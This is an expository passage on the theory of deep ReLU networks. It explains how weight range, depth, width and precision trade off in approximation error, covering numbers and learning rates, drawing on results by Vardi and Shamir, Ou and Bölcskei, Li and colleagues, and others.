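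When weights can be as large as 2, even a narrow network can multiply its input by a large factor if it has enough layers. *The Universal Approximation Power of Finite-Width Deep ReLU Networks* (Perekrestenko, Elbrächter and colleagues, 2018) proves that every ReLU network with weights up to B has an exact equivalent with weights of at most 2 and at most ⌊log₂ B⌋ + 3 times as many layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. To multiply x by 1,000, for example, the new network splits x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), doubles both nine times to get a factor of 512, then multiplies both by about 1.95 and subtracts the second from the first. ReLU doesn't change the two signals during the doubling because they are never negative.

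Each weight needs its own chain, so the width can grow from M to 2M(M + 1). If the network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and 661 parameters has weights up to 100, the equivalent network has up to 27 layers, 840 units per layer and about 16 nonzero weights for each original one. This conversion makes a uniform guarantee worse. Allowing weights up to 100 instead of 2 raises the logarithm of the covering number from about 18 to 30 per parameter, which is a much smaller increase than the one caused by having 16 times as many parameters.

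Depth pays off more when the target has a repeating structure. Let g be the function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding g into itself doubles the number of teeth each time, and the sum

x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − …

approaches x², with each new term cutting the error to a quarter. Perekrestenko and colleagues build this sum with five units per layer and weights of at most 4. Ten hidden layers come within 0.00000024 of x² for x between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer would need more than 700 units for the same accuracy, even with unlimited weights.

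### Do enormous weights ever help?

Replacing a weight of 2^1000 by repeated doubling takes a thousand layers. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, show that a fixed multiple of the depth is enough if the network only has to be accurate on average. Suppose ReLU networks with k layers and width polynomial in the number of inputs d can approximate a target using weights of any size. Then networks with 3k + 3 layers can do so too, with both width and weights polynomial in d. The target's values must not be too large, which rules out functions like 2^d · x₁, and the inputs must not concentrate in extremely small regions.

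The construction replaces arithmetic on real numbers with arithmetic on binary digits:

1. Round every input to a fine grid. The original network may be very steep, so rounding could change its output a lot, but this rarely happens. Along any one coordinate the output is made of a limited number of straight pieces. If it stays between −1 and 1, a piece steeper than 10,000 is at most 0.0002 long, and 50 such pieces cover at most 1% of an interval of length 1.
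2. Replace the weights with fractions that have a moderate number of digits and give almost the same outputs on the grid. A large system of linear inequalities shows that such fractions exist.
3. Multiply and add in binary. Threshold units with small weights can do this in a few layers. A weight of 2^1000 becomes a string of about a thousand ones and zeros, which the network stores as separate small biases.
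4. Convert the binary result back to an ordinary number.

The new network's Lipschitz constant also grows only as a power of d, so targets of this kind never require an extremely steep network. The theorem does not give the new network's size for a particular case, though, because it leaves the powers of d unspecified. The width and weights also depend exponentially on k.

Because most layers of the new network form a circuit of threshold units, the theorem also explains why it is hard to prove that extra layers help. For k ≥ 4, proving that some larger fixed number of layers can approximate a target that k layers cannot would settle questions about threshold circuits that had been open for decades when Vardi and Shamir wrote.

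Depth can also replace width, but the weights then become large. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, imitate a network of width n and depth L with one whose width depends only on the number of inputs. The narrow network encodes all the signals of a layer in the digits of a single number and decodes them one at a time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it has L times as many parameters as the original network. Keeping the weights below a constant multiplies the number of parameters by a further factor of about nL. For a network with five layers of 100 units, these factors are 5 and 500.

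### Targets without a best network

For some targets no network of a given size is the best. An example with sigmoid units was their bell-shaped derivative, and with ReLU units a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has the same effect if one measures average error. The two-unit network

s · ReLU(x + 1/(2s)) − s · ReLU(x − 1/(2s))

climbs from 0 to 1 with slope s. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, its mean squared error is 1/(24s), or 0.0004 at s = 100. As s grows, the error becomes as small as one likes but never zero, because a ReLU network cannot jump.

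The class is not closed, because a sequence of its members converges to a function outside it. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender studied this problem for networks of fixed architecture.

Clipping makes the class compact, as in Kůrková's result, so some network in the class attains the lowest possible error. For the step function, that error is above zero. With two hidden units and B = 2, the slope is at most 8, so every network in the class has an error of at least 1/(24 × 8), or about 0.005. Raising B to 20 raises the largest possible slope to 800 and reduces this lower bound to about 0.00005.

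### How many networks a weight range allows

The benefit of a larger weight range depends on how many different functions it adds to the class. The grid argument for clipped networks gives an upper limit on this number, but a cleverer cover might be much smaller. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that for large networks it cannot be. For ReLU networks with L layers of weights, width at most W and weights between −B and B, the base-two logarithm of the covering number at distance ε lies between two fixed multiples of

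W²L · log₂( (W + 1)^L · B^L / ε ).

The factor W²L is roughly the number of parameters, and the logarithm is roughly the number of bits per parameter. The upper bound has a constant of 30 and holds for every size, while the lower bound requires W and L to be at least 60. Both require B ≥ 1 and ε below ½, and both hold whether distance means the largest difference between two functions or the average difference over the unit cube.

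To prove the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei construct a large collection of networks that differ from one another by more than 2ε. Roughly half of the layers produce a zigzag line with a number of corners proportional to W²L, and the heights of these corners are tiny at first. Each remaining layer can multiply the heights by about BW/2. Each corner can therefore take many distinguishable heights, and the logarithm of the number of heights is proportional to L · log(WB) + log(1/ε). The height of each corner can be chosen independently of the others.

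The constants in the two bounds differ greatly. A network with 60 layers of 60 units has about 212,000 parameters, but the zigzag in the proof has only nine corners. So the theorem gives how fast the class grows with W, L and B, but not a usable estimate of its size.

It does show that a better way of covering the class would not greatly improve the uniform guarantee for deep clipped networks. Any large improvement has to use something else, such as the weights that training finds or the fact that real data fill only a small part of the cube.

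The bounds also limit how coarsely one can store a network's weights. The grid in the upper bound uses steps of 2^(−32) to keep every network with three layers of width 100 and B = 1 within 0.001 of its original outputs, and steps of 2^(−416) for 60 layers. The lower bound implies that, in the worst case, any scheme that keeps the network the same size needs at least a fixed fraction of the bits this grid uses. Compression methods that round trained weights to 4 bits work because trained networks are far from this worst case.

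In regression, Ou and Bölcskei use their bounds to remove a factor of log⁶ m from the best earlier error rate for learning Lipschitz functions with deep networks, where m is the number of examples. For functions of one input, the remaining rate is m^(−2/3), the best that any method can achieve. Ignoring constants, the older bound m^(−2/3) · ln⁶ m falls below 1 only after about 26 trillion examples.

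### Trading width against weight range

In *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) determine what approximation error remains for each combination of width and weight range, a question Liu and colleagues had left open.

The targets are β-Hölder functions on the d-dimensional unit cube, with values between −1 and 1 and β between 0 and 1. If the coordinates of two inputs differ by at most t, the outputs differ by at most t^β. When β = 1, these are the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. A smaller β allows steeper changes over short distances. The square root, for example, has β = ½.

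Li and colleagues use a special activation. For negative t it equals 2^t − 1, and for positive t it is a triangular wave that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and repeats. It never magnifies differences. With a fixed number of layers, the average error for the hardest target is, up to constant factors,

[N² ln(eNB)]^(−β/d).

Here N is the width, which must be at least 2d + 3, and B is the weight range (T in the paper), which must be at least 1. The required depth depends on how one averages the error, and 19 hidden layers are enough for squared error. The table shows the quantity in brackets, which acts as the effective size of the network.

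| Width N | B = 1 | B = 1,000 | B = 1 million | Gain from 1 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 330 | 1,021 | 1,712 | 5.2 times |
| 20 | 1,598 | 4,361 | 7,124 | 4.5 times |
| 100 | 56,052 | 125,129 | 194,207 | 3.5 times |

For a network of width 10, raising the weight range from 1 to a million helps about as much as doubling the width. With three inputs and β = 1, the larger weights reduce the error by 42%, and doubling the width reduces it by 41%. Wider networks gain less from large weights.

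Repeatedly reducing the error by enlarging the weights soon makes them impractically large. The next table starts from a network with N = 10, B = 1, two inputs and β = 1, and shows the error being reduced by increasing either N or B alone. It omits constant factors.

| Error, relative to the start | Width needed if B stays at 1 | Weight range needed if the width stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 19 | 20,000 |
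| ¼ | 35 | 3 × 10^21 |
| ⅛ | 65 | 2 × 10^90 |

Large weights help because one weight can store a table of values. In the simplest version, the first layers work out which of K grid cells contains the input, and the exponential part of the activation turns the cell's number i into 2^(−i/(K+1)) − 1. The network then multiplies this result by a huge integer and applies the triangular wave. For any list of K values, some integer makes the wave's outputs for the K cells close to those values, just as a single weight in sin(wx) can encode any labelling. For ten cells and an accuracy of 0.1, the proof allows for weights of up to 6 × 10^41, a 139-bit number, although ten values at that accuracy contain only about 33 bits of information.

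A second, more efficient construction uses the fact that, on a fine enough grid, rounded values of a Hölder function in neighbouring cells differ by at most one step. It stores only a starting value and a list of steps of −1, 0 or 1. A network with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 nonzero parameters (43 for two inputs) can then approximate every target to any accuracy ε. The logarithm of B has to grow as (1/ε)^(d/β), so with two inputs and β = 1, reducing the error tenfold requires weights with 100 times as many digits.

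No activation with bounded slope improves on the law, up to constants. The proof uses the same idea as Lanthaler's memory limit. The entropy of the Hölder class is of order (1/ε)^(d/β), and the logarithm of the size of a grid of clipped networks must be at least that large. This logarithm is of order N² ln(eNB), plus a term for the accuracy. Essentially the same quantity therefore limits the approximation error and determines the uniform guarantee.

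The error depends on weight precision in a similar way. If every weight has b bits, including its sign, the best error is of order (N²b)^(−β/d). This holds for every b ≥ 2, and at b = 2 the only weights are −1, 0 and 1. Ten units per layer with 32-bit weights therefore give the same error, up to constants, as 40 units per layer with 2-bit weights. The lower bound comes from counting the networks, so it applies to every activation.

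### Why ReLU networks gain so little

For ReLU networks of fixed depth, unlimited weights cannot replace growing width. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that with 29 hidden layers, width at least 48d and no limit on the weights, the best mean squared error corresponds to an average error of order

[N² ln(eN)]^(−β/d).

This is the law for the special activation at B = 1.

The reason is that a ReLU network's size limits how many bends its output can have. Along a line, a network with three layers of weights and width 10 has at most 20³ = 8,000 straight pieces, whatever its weights are. Large weights can move or sharpen the bends but cannot raise this limit. By contrast, a single unit with a triangular-wave activation and an inner weight of a million has a million pieces between 0 and 1. For networks with logistic sigmoid or tanh activations, size alone also limits how often the output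 can oscillate.

Results by Ou and Bölcskei imply that, with one input and β = 1, ReLU networks with weights between −1 and 1 reach the best order possible with unlimited weights, so clipping loses at most a constant factor. For more inputs, Li and colleagues list a construction by Fan and Gu that comes within a logarithmic factor of the same width, using weights that grow as a power of N. Li and colleagues describe the best error for a given width and weight range as still open for the standard activations.

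For one input and targets with s bounded derivatives, Liu and colleagues prove that the error of a ReLU network with L layers, width N and any weights falls no faster than N^(−2·min(L−1, s)), up to logarithmic factors. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh reach N^(−2s) with six layers and moderately large weights. If s = 10, doubling the width of a six-layer network can reduce the worst-case error about a thousandfold with ReLU and about a millionfold with tanh. ReLU networks need more layers to match the tanh rate, because larger weights do not improve theirs.

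A small change to ReLU removes the limit on bends. Adding 0.01 times Li and colleagues' activation to ReLU gives an increasing function that differs from ReLU by at most 0.01. Networks with this activation follow the precision law once each weight has at least 136 bits.

### Many optimal networks for one sample size

When a network learns from m noisy examples, Li and colleagues bound the expected squared error by a sum of order

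[N² ln(eNB)]^(−2β/d) + N² ln(emNB)/m.

The first part is the approximation error and the second the estimation error, as in Barron's balance, but the weight range now appears in both. The two are of the same order when

N² ln(eNB) = m^(d/(2β+d)),

and the total then falls as m^(−2β/(2β+d)). No method can achieve a faster rate over all β-Hölder targets. The additional ln m in the estimation error does no harm. If the width grows as a power of m, ln m is comparable to ln N, and if the width is fixed, N² ln m is small beside the total.

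The networks that satisfy this condition range from narrow ones with very large weights to wide ones with weights between −1 and 1. The table lists examples for two inputs and β = 1, where the effective size should be √m, and again omits constants.

| Width N | Weight range for a million examples | Weight range for 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 million | 2 × 10^87 |
| 10 | 810 | 10^42 |
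| 16 | about 1 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 46 | none, since the network is already too large | about 1 |

The clipping range therefore need not affect the rate of learning if the width changes with it. A similar curve, N²b = √m, relates width to precision. For a million examples, 22 units per layer with 2-bit weights and 10 units per layer with 10-bit weights both lie on this curve.

These rates omit large constants. With two inputs, a million examples, N = 16 and B = 1, the explicit constants in the proof put the bound on the estimation error alone above 400, although the squared error cannot exceed 4. The theorem also assumes that the inputs do not concentrate too strongly in any region.

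The most restrictive assumption is that the network's training error is within 1/m of the lowest in the whole class. The theorem gives no method for finding such a network, and ordinary gradient methods seem unable to find one at the narrow end of the curve. An optimiser that moves each weight by 0.00005 per step, as in the Wasserstein GAN experiments, would need about 770 billion steps to reach a weight of 38 million. The standard 32-bit format cannot hold a weight of 10^42, and even a small error in such a weight would corrupt the table of values it stores. Li and colleagues name efficient and numerically stable training of these networks as an important open direction.
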